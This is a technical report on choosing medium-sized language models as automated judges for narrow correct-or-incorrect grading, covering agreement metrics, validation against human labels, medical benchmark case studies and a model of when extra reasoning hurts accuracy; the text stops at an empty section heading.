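# Medium-Sized Models as Automated Judges on Constrained Tasks

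## What an automated judge does and why its size matters

An automated judge is a language model that scores or labels the output of another AI system. The term includes the prompt, because the same model can return different verdicts under different instructions. Researchers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended answers. One evaluation can require tens of thousands of verdicts, and available models differ in price by a factor of ten. The cautious choice is the largest model the budget allows. The benefit of the extra size is least clear when the judgment is narrow, such as marking an answer correct or incorrect.

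Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, include a small example of this kind in one of their judge prompts. The question asks for the multiplicative inverse of 7 in GF(29), which is the number that, multiplied by 7, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 29. The reference answer is 25, since 7 × 25 = 175 = 6 × 29 + 1. The candidate answer is 21. The judge receives the question and both answers, and should return FALSE because 7 × 21 = 147, which leaves a remainder of 2.

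A one-line program could have caught that mismatch. A language model is useful when the candidate answer is −4, which is the same element of GF(29) as 25, or when the 25 comes at the end of a page of working. The prompt instructs the judge to accept equivalent forms, but to fail a response that reaches the right value through a critical error. Another evaluator might well leave out that strict rule, so even a two-way verdict depends on the criterion chosen.

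Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, a study of 16 small judges, write this kind of judge as a function:

$$f^{(B)}: Q \times G \times R \to V$$

An automated judge takes a question from Q, a reference from G and a response from R, and returns a verdict from V. A template turns the three texts into a prompt, the model generates at most B tokens (words or pieces of words), and a parser looks for the verdict in the model's output. If the parser finds none, the result is "Undefined", so a judge can fail through bad formatting as well as bad judgment. B is the reasoning budget. Ten tokens leave room for a one-word verdict, while 8,192 leave room for pages of working.

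### Constrained and open-ended judgments

A judgment is constrained when the judge chooses from a small fixed set of answers and a stated criterion or reference answer determines which one is right. The GF(29) case meets both conditions. A judge that compares two chatbot replies may have only three options (A, B or a tie), but the prompt doesn't define "better". A judge that rates an essay from 1 to 10 has more options, and no fact makes the essay a 7 rather than a 6.

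In an early experiment, giving GPT-4 a reference answer reduced its grading errors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted how often it passed a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 gradings under the default prompt. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and added its solution to the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on their own, so the wrong answers in the prompt seem to have misled it, and the reference gave it another solution to check them against.

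Open-ended ratings also depend on choices, such as the numerical range of the scale, that barely arise with two labels. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate sentences for toxicity, changing only the numerical range (say, from 1–7 to −3–3) could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In their other task, the models marked answers to 600 difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect against a reference, and all 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting gave the same verdict on 429 items.

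Skill at one kind of judging also does not reliably carry over to the other. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate of Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges at correct-or-incorrect verdicts. It came ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5, where the researchers compared the judges' ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model that always reasons at length first, came first at rating and fifth on the binary task. Skill at ordinary classification is also an imperfect guide to skill at judging. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) ranked 22 models on both tasks, and GPT-5.6-Luna came tenth at classifying and second at judging.

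The field's early default came from open-ended work. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and compared its choices between chatbot replies with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85 percent of cases, against 81 percent between two humans, and "over 80 percent agreement" became the standard argument for automated judging. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies swapped places. With both counted as ties, agreement falls to 66 and 63 percent. The labels are also preferences, so they are weak evidence about verdicts that have a right answer. On a separate set of crowd votes, again without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83 percent of the time and GPT-4 87 percent, an early hint that weaker judges were not so far behind. GPT-4's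 larger advantage was that it gave a definite verdict on many more pairs.

### What counts as medium-sized

Size normally means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The sizes called "medium" have changed over time and still vary between papers. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2-Medium had 355 million parameters and the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) uses "medium" for models of 7 or 8 billion. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter, sets the range at 15 to 70 billion. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) sets it at 8 to 30 billion, which makes a model with 40 billion parameters large rather than medium.

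Some of the disagreement about size is convention, but some arises because the models keep changing. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, hardly anyone on OpenRouter used medium-sized open models before Qwen2.5 Coder 32B came out in November 2024. Smaller models also keep improving. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on standard reasoning tests. Li's own measurements show no such gain in recall of obscure facts, which still tracks parameter count. This difference may favour smaller judges on constrained tasks, because a reference answer supplies the fact the judge would otherwise have to recall, though Li did not test judging. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) avoids parameter thresholds because they go out of date, and instead defines a small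 model as one that runs on ordinary consumer devices.

Hardware is often the reason for choosing a medium-sized model. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested mostly models of 17 to 32 billion parameters because a research funder could run them quickly on specialised equipment or slowly on a standard personal computer.

In this report, a medium-sized model has roughly 14 to 70 billion parameters. If the developer publishes no parameter count, the term covers models in the middle or cheaper tiers of the developer's price list. Phi-4 is at the bottom of the parameter range, although Laddha and colleagues call it small.

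The second half of the definition is necessary because the developers of the most widely used commercial models often withhold their parameter counts. The contact-centre comparison lists "API" in the size column for one of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives lower bounds on size from how accurately a model continues famous texts. Li used 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity, calibrated on 93 open models of known size, and produced estimates accurate to within about a factor of three in either direction. A commercial model that Li's method puts at 60 billion parameters could therefore have anywhere from roughly 20 billion to 180 billion. Estimates from price and speed are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

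So price tier stands in for size. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page from August 2026 lists prices per million input and output tokens of $10 and $50 for Fable 5, $5 and $25 for Opus 5, $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5, and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. The table also gives speed and context length, but no parameter counts.

Those prices make the stakes easy to work out. Laddha and colleagues give the cost of N verdicts as

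$$C = N(\alpha B_{in} + \beta B)$$

where α and β are the prices per input and output token, B_in is the length of the prompt and B the length of the judge's reply. Take 10,000 verdicts with prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the judge writes ten tokens each time, the job costs $52.50 on Opus 5 and $10.50 on Haiku 4.5. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the bills are $550 and $110. Long reasoning on the cheap model costs twice as much as a quick verdict on the expensive one, so the reasoning budget deserves at least as much attention as the tier.

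Even so, tier is a rough proxy. In 2024 Anthropic gave the name Opus to its most capable Claude 3 model. By November 2026 the name had moved to the middle of the range, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page recommended Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday work, with Fable above it. Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to ability across model families. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a 4.7-billion-parameter model outscored a 35.5-billion-parameter one on the same eighteen tasks. The larger model used only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which is common in current designs and makes "size" ambiguous even when the developer publishes it. The study tested agent tasks, not judging, but the same caution applies to any comparison of judges from different developers.

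### Validity and repeatability

A judge's validity is how well its verdicts agree with the gold standard, the human-derived labels researchers test it against. Its repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict when run again on the same input. Verdicts can change between runs because a language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. Users can reduce the randomness, but verdicts may still vary.

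When there are only two possible verdicts, a highly accurate judge must also be highly repeatable. Two runs can differ only on items where one of them is wrong, so if each run is right on a share *a* of the items, the runs differ on at most 2(1 − *a*) of them. A judge that is 95 percent accurate on each run must therefore give the same verdict on at least 90 percent of the items. However, a repeatable judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that answers "correct" to everything is perfectly repeatable, but it scores 40 percent on a test where 40 percent of the answers are right.

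This happens in practice, though less starkly. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite a study of two small local judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that larger models judged better overall, while smaller ones gave more consistent verdicts. Getting the same answers from repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate. In one way, random errors are easier to handle than a mistake the judge makes every time, because repeated runs expose them and a majority vote can remove some of them.

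Agreement with other judges is a third property, easily confused with validity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an average accuracy of 96.5 percent on their correct-or-incorrect task. But for 553 of the 600 items, the "true" label was the majority verdict of the judges under test, which had agreed at a rate of at least 90 percent. People decided only the remaining 47. If the judges shared a mistake on one of the 553, it counted as a correct verdict. The figure shows that these judges rarely disagree, and it probably overstates how often they are right.

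### Three separate claims

The argument for using medium-sized judges on constrained tasks depends on three claims. The accuracy claim is that a medium-sized judge matches the gold standard about as well as a larger one, or well enough for the job. The stability claim is that its verdicts are more repeatable than a larger judge's. The reasoning claim is that elaborate reasoning makes narrow verdicts worse, an effect known as overthinking.

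How accurate a judge needs to be depends on the job. A judge that errs on 3 percent of items can safely rank two systems that are ten points apart, but may reverse the order of two that are one point apart. The direction of the errors also matters, because two equally accurate judges may differ in whether they pass wrong answers or fail right ones.

The accuracy claim can be true even if the stability claim is false. For example, a medium-sized and a large judge might both be right 95 percent of the time, but on a second run the medium-sized one might change 6 percent of its verdicts and the large one 1 percent. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found roughly the reverse for smaller models, which were stable but less accurate.

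The reasoning claim is different because it compares a judge with itself at two reasoning budgets, so it could be true of even the largest model. If long reasoning cut a large judge's accuracy from 97 to 95 percent, while a medium-sized judge reached at most 88 percent and changed its verdicts more often, overthinking would be real, but the large judge on a short budget would still be the better choice. The claim can also be false when smaller judges do well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and the low-priced Claude Haiku 4.5. All 60 of their judge designs were at least 92.7 percent accurate, subject to the earlier caveat about labels, and lowering the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor the direction of the errors.

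Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for another. To argue from overthinking that smaller judges are preferable, one would need to explain why a larger model would reason more, or reason worse, about a simple comparison.

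## Testing a choice of judge against human labels

Anyone choosing between a medium-sized judge and a larger one can test the accuracy claim on their own task with a few hundred to a few thousand human-labelled items. The evaluator first samples items, has several people label each one independently, settles their disagreements, and measures how well the labellers agreed. The evaluator then runs the candidate judges, compares them on the same items, and confirms the winner on items not used to choose it. Evaluators sometimes skip a step, which usually changes what their results mean.

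### Building the gold standard

The sample should come from the material the judge will grade in use, with the same kinds of question and answers from the same kinds of system. It also needs enough items with the rarer label. If 3 percent of answers are wrong, 200 random items will include about six wrong ones, too few to show whether a judge catches them. An evaluator can add more wrong answers, but the agreement figure then describes the enriched sample and not the usual mix. The evaluator should also set aside the confirmation items at this stage, before anyone has seen a verdict.

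Two labels per item are enough to reveal disagreement, and a third can break ties. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a test of 54 judges by Nvidia researchers, had three people compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and mark it right, partly right or wrong. The labellers had degrees and relevant experience. They began with worked examples and a pilot of 350 tasks, and had to reach 80 percent accuracy before the real labelling. Labellers should not see each other's labels or any judge's verdict, because a plausible verdict is easy to accept.

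The white paper *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), from the company Forum AI, describes a careful way to settle disagreements between raters. Senior experts write the standards, and a largely separate group applies them. If the raters disagree about an item, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company rewrites it, since the wording is probably ambiguous. Disagreements that clearer wording wouldn't resolve go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. Once the labelling protocol is final, the standards stay fixed and only the judge changes. Otherwise an evaluator could raise agreement by changing the labels to match the judge's. The same risk arises when evaluators correct gold labels after inspecting a judge's errors.

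The human baseline has to come from the original labels, before anyone settles the disagreements, because afterwards each item has only one label, with no other to compare it to.

### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two labellers, or a judge and the gold standard, give the same label:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of matching labels}}{\text{number of items}}$$

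Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here p₁ₖ is the share of items the first labeller gives label k, and p₂ₖ is the same share for the second. P_e is how often the two would match if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

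Macro-F1 scores each label separately and takes the average over the K labels:

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F1_k$$

TPₖ is the number of items that both the judge and the gold standard label k. FPₖ is the number that only the judge labels k, and FNₖ is the number that only the gold standard labels k.

Suppose 100 answers include 90 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones. A judge that always returns "correct" matches 90 labels. Chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Its F1 is 0.95 on the common label and 0 on the rare one, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. Now take a judge that catches 8 of the 10 incorrect answers but also fails 8 of the correct ones. It too matches 90 labels, yet it is far more useful:

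| Judge | Percent agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "correct" | 90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Catches 8 of 10 errors, fails 8 correct answers | 90 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label dominates. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians reviewed about 1,000 grading criteria. They gave the same verdict 93.7 percent of the time, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every verdict was "no issue" and chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. It is safer to report kappa or macro-F1 together with percent agreement and the share of items with each label.

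Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores could have a 0.95 correlation with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

A judge can also score well overall but fail at the job it is meant to do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Using GPT-5's ratings to choose one of the four answers achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Rating answers from 0 to 100 is an open-ended task, but a judge that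 marks answers correct or incorrect could fail similarly, by passing answers to easy questions and failing answers to hard ones. If the judge will compare systems on the same questions, the test should include several systems' answers to each question.

### How many items

If a judge agrees with the gold standard on a share p of n independent items, the 95 percent interval around p is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

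With 95 percent agreement on 93 items, the margin is 4.4 points either way. The formula is rough this close to 100 percent, and a more exact method gives a range of about 88 to 98 percent. The judge made about five mistakes, so two more or two fewer would move its score by two points. A test of this size can rule out a bad judge, but it can't distinguish a judge that is right 93 percent of the time from one that is right 96 percent. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 1,800 items.

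The formula underestimates the uncertainty when items come in groups. A benchmark might apply a dozen criteria to one answer, and a judge that misreads the answer may get several of them wrong. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over whole groups. Hisada and colleagues had a gold standard of 77 conversations. They drew 77 conversations from it at random with replacement, recalculated the score, repeated this 2,000 times, and used the spread of the results as the interval. Landesberg resampled prompts for the same reason.

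### Comparing judges on the same items

Two judges' separate confidence intervals are a poor guide to which judge is better. Some items are easy for both judges and others are hard for both, and this shared variation widens both intervals without affecting the difference between the judges' scores.

When there are only two possible labels and two judges disagree on an item, exactly one of them is right. Let b be the number of items that only judge A gets right and c the number that only judge B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of items, because the items on which the judges agree cancel out. McNemar's test checks whether the split between b and c is more uneven than coin tosses would plausibly produce.

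Suppose that on 500 items, judge A is right 475 times (95 percent) and judge B 460 times (92 percent). Their separate confidence intervals overlap, but A may still be clearly better. If the judges differ on only 19 items and A is right on 17 of them, A is almost certainly better, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand tests. If the judges shared no errors, they would differ on 65 items, and A would be right on 40 of them. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs an item-by-item comparison to tell them apart.

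This also saves labelling. To find which of two judges is more accurate on a two-way verdict, people need to label only the items where the judges disagree. These labels don't show how accurate each judge is, because both may be wrong on some items where they agree.

Choosing among many candidates adds another source of error, because the winner's score is partly luck. If nine judges were all 95 percent accurate and made their errors independently, the best would typically score about 98 percent on 93 items. Real judges share many errors, which shrinks the effect, but the winner's score on the items used to choose it will still tend to overstate its accuracy. Scoring the winner on new items removes this bias.

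Forum AI used a held-out test set. Its experts agreed with each other on whether news answers were neutral at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, and its judge reached an F1 of 0.86 against their consensus. Alpha, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement, so the two numbers are not comparable and the higher one doesn't mean that the judge outdid the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues recommend using the same measure for people and the judge during calibration, which also makes sense for final results.

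### HealthBench: the physicians' test of a grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a list of physician-written criteria for grading an answer. One criterion is "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". A language model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". This is a constrained judgment, although some criteria leave a lot of room for interpretation.

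To test the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one of 34 widely applicable "consensus" criteria. Between two and five physicians labelled each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 labels from 186 physicians, 77 percent of them "met". A judge that always returned "met" would therefore match 77 percent of the labels. The physicians themselves were unanimous on 77.5 percent of cases, so this judge would look about as good as a physician on raw agreement, although its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

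GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI chose, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026), an audit of Google's AI search summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 of the physicians' judgments and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026), a project that trains open medical models, ran Gemma-4-31B on all 29,511 cases. The model scored 0.698, with an interval from 0.692 to 0.705, and the physicians scored 0.672. These two scores are comparable because the test scores the judge against individual physicians' labels and each physician against the others who labelled the same case.

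A 31-billion-parameter open model scores above the physician baseline and within about a point of GPT-4.1. It is harder to tell whether this difference is real, because the two scores come from separate studies and a paired test can't be run without a count of the cases on which the two graders differ.

Similar scores on this test did not make the graders interchangeable. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose HealthBench results OpenAI had already published with GPT-4.1 as grader:

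| Grader of gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

OpenAI and Theimer-Lienhard's team generated their answers separately, which might explain part of the gap between the top two rows. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since OpenAI's own score for the model rose only to 57.6 at the highest reasoning effort. In the bottom two rows, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-30B-A3B graded identical answers, so differences in the answers can't explain why the scores they gave differ by more than nine points.

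More important for validation, Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on those written for individual conversations. The physicians in OpenAI's test labelled only consensus criteria, so their labels can't be used to tell which grader is right about the other criteria, which make up most of the benchmark. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only when the same grader produced them, and they don't compare their own results with published ones.

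### JHealthBench-L: choosing a grader by rules set beforehand

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and needed a grader for the result. Two physicians per conversation judged whether an existing answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled disagreements. After exclusions, 997 gold labels on 77 conversations remained, and 48 percent of the labels were "met". The two physicians had agreed on 75.6 percent of the items whose wording did not change during review (kappa 0.51, macro-F1 0.756).

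The team fixed its selection rules before comparing any judges. The main measure was macro-F1 against the gold labels, which the paper calls balanced F1, and the physicians' score of 0.756 was the reference. A candidate counted as "not inferior" if the 95 percent bootstrap interval for its difference from the best candidate stayed above −0.03. Among these candidates, the team preferred a model it could run in its own laboratory, then the cheapest commercial model. The team would exclude any judge with more than 1 percent unreadable verdicts after ten retries, more than 1 percent truncated replies, or less than 90 percent agreement with itself over three gradings.

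Nine candidates took part:

| Judge and reasoning setting | Macro-F1 | Difference from best (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, none | 0.851 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.001 (−0.024 to 0.022) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −0.004 (−0.025 to 0.016) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.846 | −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.016) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium | 0.825 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, none | 0.824 | −0.027 (−0.050 to −0.006) |
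| Qwen3.8-27B, low | 0.820 | −0.031 (−0.054 to −0.010) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 0.820 | −0.031 (−0.057 to −0.007) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.056 (−0.086 to −0.026) |

Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning became the main grader. Its three gradings scored between 0.845 and 0.852, and any two matched on at least 92 percent of items. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort became the second grader. It cost about a seventh as much per judgment as Opus 5.5. No candidate produced an unreadable or truncated verdict.

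The table is good evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model can match a much more expensive one on this task. The top four are statistically tied and come from three developers, so the table isn't evidence that smaller models are better. It also shows that pairing narrows the intervals on differences between judges. The interval around Qwen's own score is about ±0.024. If the other judges' scores are about as uncertain, treating two of them as independent would give a margin of about ±0.034 on their difference, while the paired intervals for the top four are closer to ±0.022. With the wider margin, a candidate would have had to score higher than Qwen to pass the −0.03 rule.

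The reference line of 0.756 is less impressive than it looks. All nine candidates cleared it, including the weakest, and simple arithmetic explains why. If two physicians each give the right verdict with probability q and err independently, they agree with each other with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For q = 0.858 this comes to 0.756, so two people who are each right about 86 percent of the time will agree with each other only about 76 percent of the time. The table compares judges with the settled labels, whereas the reference line compares one physician's unsettled labels with another's. The paper's appendix gives directly comparable figures for the physicians, whose own labels score 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold standard. Those scores are somewhat inflated because the gold standard was derived from the same labels. Even so, Qwen's score of 0.851 is roughly level with one physician's,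 rather than far above both.

Hisada and colleagues had no fresh set of Japanese labels to confirm their choice of grader, but they did check it indirectly on 52 conversations that also appear in OpenAI's physician test. On the English versions, the graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the 0.728 that those physicians reached with each other. The gold labels also covered answers from only three commercial models, while the chosen grader went on to score 18 models, some with only 8 billion parameters.

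### A test with reference answers

People agree more when they have a reference answer. In Judge's Verdict, the average kappa between two labellers was 0.801, compared with 0.51 for the physicians in JHealthBench-L. Judge's Verdict also measured each judge's kappa with each of the three labellers and averaged the results, so the judges and the human baseline are on the same scale.

Their 54 judges include several families with models of different sizes:

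| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 | |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |

In each family, the medium-sized model agrees with people much better than the small one. Moving from medium to large adds only 0.03 for Qwen2.5 and nothing for Llama 3.1. Some expensive commercial models, including GPT-4o (0.728) and GPT-5-chat (0.720), did worse than all three medium-sized ones. These models are now old. The paper gives no intervals for the kappas, but the 0.008 difference between the two larger Llama models is probably noise. The drop from medium to small is too large and too consistent to be noise.

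Han and colleagues also sort the judges by how many standard deviations they fall from the human average, and label 23 of them "human-like" and four "super-consistent". The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so the kappas are a safer guide. Han and colleagues are rightly unsure how to interpret the four judges that agree with people more than people agree with each other. These judges may make fewer mistakes than a human labeller, or they may follow the majority view and miss distinctions that a careful minority noticed.

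### What limits a gold standard

The physicians in the HealthBench test disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of all cases have only two labels. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so even an ideal judge could match only about 89 percent of the individual labels.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of these splits. The physician's identity explained 2.4 percent of the variation in labels and the criterion explained 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained by either. A few eccentric physicians were not to blame, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4 percent where only the medicine was uncertain and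 13.2 percent where nothing was.

This suggests that evaluators can reduce disagreement by writing fuller items, though perhaps not by much, since whether information was missing explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. No physician labelled the same case twice, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the rest comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

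A common response to expert disagreement is to keep only the items on which all the experts agree. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did this in a separate test in which judges picked the better of two answers to a medical question. On 576 pairs with a unanimous verdict from at least two clinicians, Gemma-4-31B agreed with the clinicians 76.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.583. The filter gives cleaner labels but removes the contested items, so it probably overstates how well the judge would do on ordinary ones. The same test also shows that a judge can match human agreement and still be unreliable. On the narrower question of which answer was safer, the judge's kappa with clinicians was 0.311 and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306, both too low to rely on.

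Settling disagreements assumes that each item has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have more than one defensible label, even for a single careful rater. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. Every rater may be certain, or every rater may think both answers reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. The forced choices look the same in both cases, and the paper proves that no amount of such data can distinguish them unless raters have instructions for what to do when both labels fit.

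People and models may resolve the same doubt in different directions, so a judge can share people's view of which labels are defensible and still lose marks for picking a different one. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced-choice labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several defensible labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30 percent less consistent with people's. The researchers didn't have people's full sets of defensible labels for these tasks, so they simulated them over a range of assumptions. The result therefore shows how badly the standard method can fail but doesn't establish how often it fails.

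They suggest four remedies, depending on what the evaluator can still change:

- Add an option such as "maybe" and state exactly when to use it.
- If that is impractical, let raters mark every label they find reasonable, and compare those sets with the judge's.
- If forced-choice labels already exist, collect both kinds of label on a small subset. About 100 items worked almost as well as complete data in the simulations.
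- If nothing more can be collected, compare the judge's spread of answers with the spread of human answers instead of reducing each item to a majority label.

The first remedy is usually practical when a judge marks answers correct or incorrect against a reference answer. For example, the prompt can state whether rounding counts as an error. Sometimes the criterion itself is faulty. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." No label for that criterion is more defensible than another, so a judge's score on it carries no information.

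A judge that agrees well with people on one kind of material may also fail to do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-verified labels to check judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Such judges had agreed closely with people in earlier tests, but their accuracy often fell close to chance on responses that differed in style, source model and subject. The sample was harder than everyday material because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. That filter removes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and leaves a larger share of responses likely to mislead more than one judge.

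The judges in that audit were specialised safety classifiers, and harmfulness is a vaguer standard than a reference answer, so a fall that steep is less likely for a judge that checks answers against a key. Checking for a fall still takes little work. When an evaluator starts grading a new kind of system, people can label a few hundred of the system's answers and compare the judge's agreement with those labels to the earlier figure.

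## Why a larger judge might do worse on a narrow question

In the JHealthBench-L comparison, Qwen3.8-27B graded better without reasoning than with it. Researchers who worked with panels of judges had earlier suspected GPT-4 of over-reasoning. Results like these suggest an argument against larger judges:

1. A narrow judgment needs only one comparison, for example between a candidate answer and a reference answer.
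2. Longer reasoning brings in other things: outside knowledge, new readings of the criterion, and doubts.
3. Any of these can overturn a correct first verdict.
4. Larger models reason at greater length.
5. Larger models are therefore worse at narrow judgments.

The premises alone don't establish that a larger judge would do worse on a narrow question, because longer reasoning can also correct a wrong first verdict, and a larger model may make fewer errors to begin with.

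### A simple model of second thoughts

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A judge's first verdict is right with probability p. Further reasoning spoils a right verdict with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,a$$

Suppose reasoning corrects 40 percent of a judge's wrong first verdicts and makes 3 percent of its right ones wrong. If first verdicts are 95 percent accurate, then out of 1,000 verdicts, reasoning corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones and makes about 29 of the 950 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls by about 0.9 points. If first verdicts are 70 percent accurate, reasoning corrects 120 and makes 21 wrong, so accuracy rises by 9.9 points. The results differ because easy questions leave fewer errors to correct.

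The two effects balance when p = b/(a + b), which is 93 percent here. At p = 0.95, reasoning has to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one for the effects to balance. That ratio is hard to reach, so overthinking is plausible on constrained judgments.

The losses are small, though. A large judge whose first verdicts are 95 percent accurate would only fall behind a medium-sized judge that answers immediately if their initial accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

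The model also predicts that long reasoning will start to do harm sooner on easy questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. The researchers cut the reasoning off at set lengths or prolonged it by appending the word "Wait". Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and about 8,000 on the hardest, then fell slightly. On 60 competition problems, one model's accuracy went from 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens to 54.9 percent at 16,000, a difference of less than one problem. The paper also reports that, beyond 12,000 tokens, 79 correct answers became wrong and 24 wrong answers became correct. Those counts can't be right if accuracy barely moved, so the paper's figures warrant some caution.

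### How often reasoning spoils a right answer

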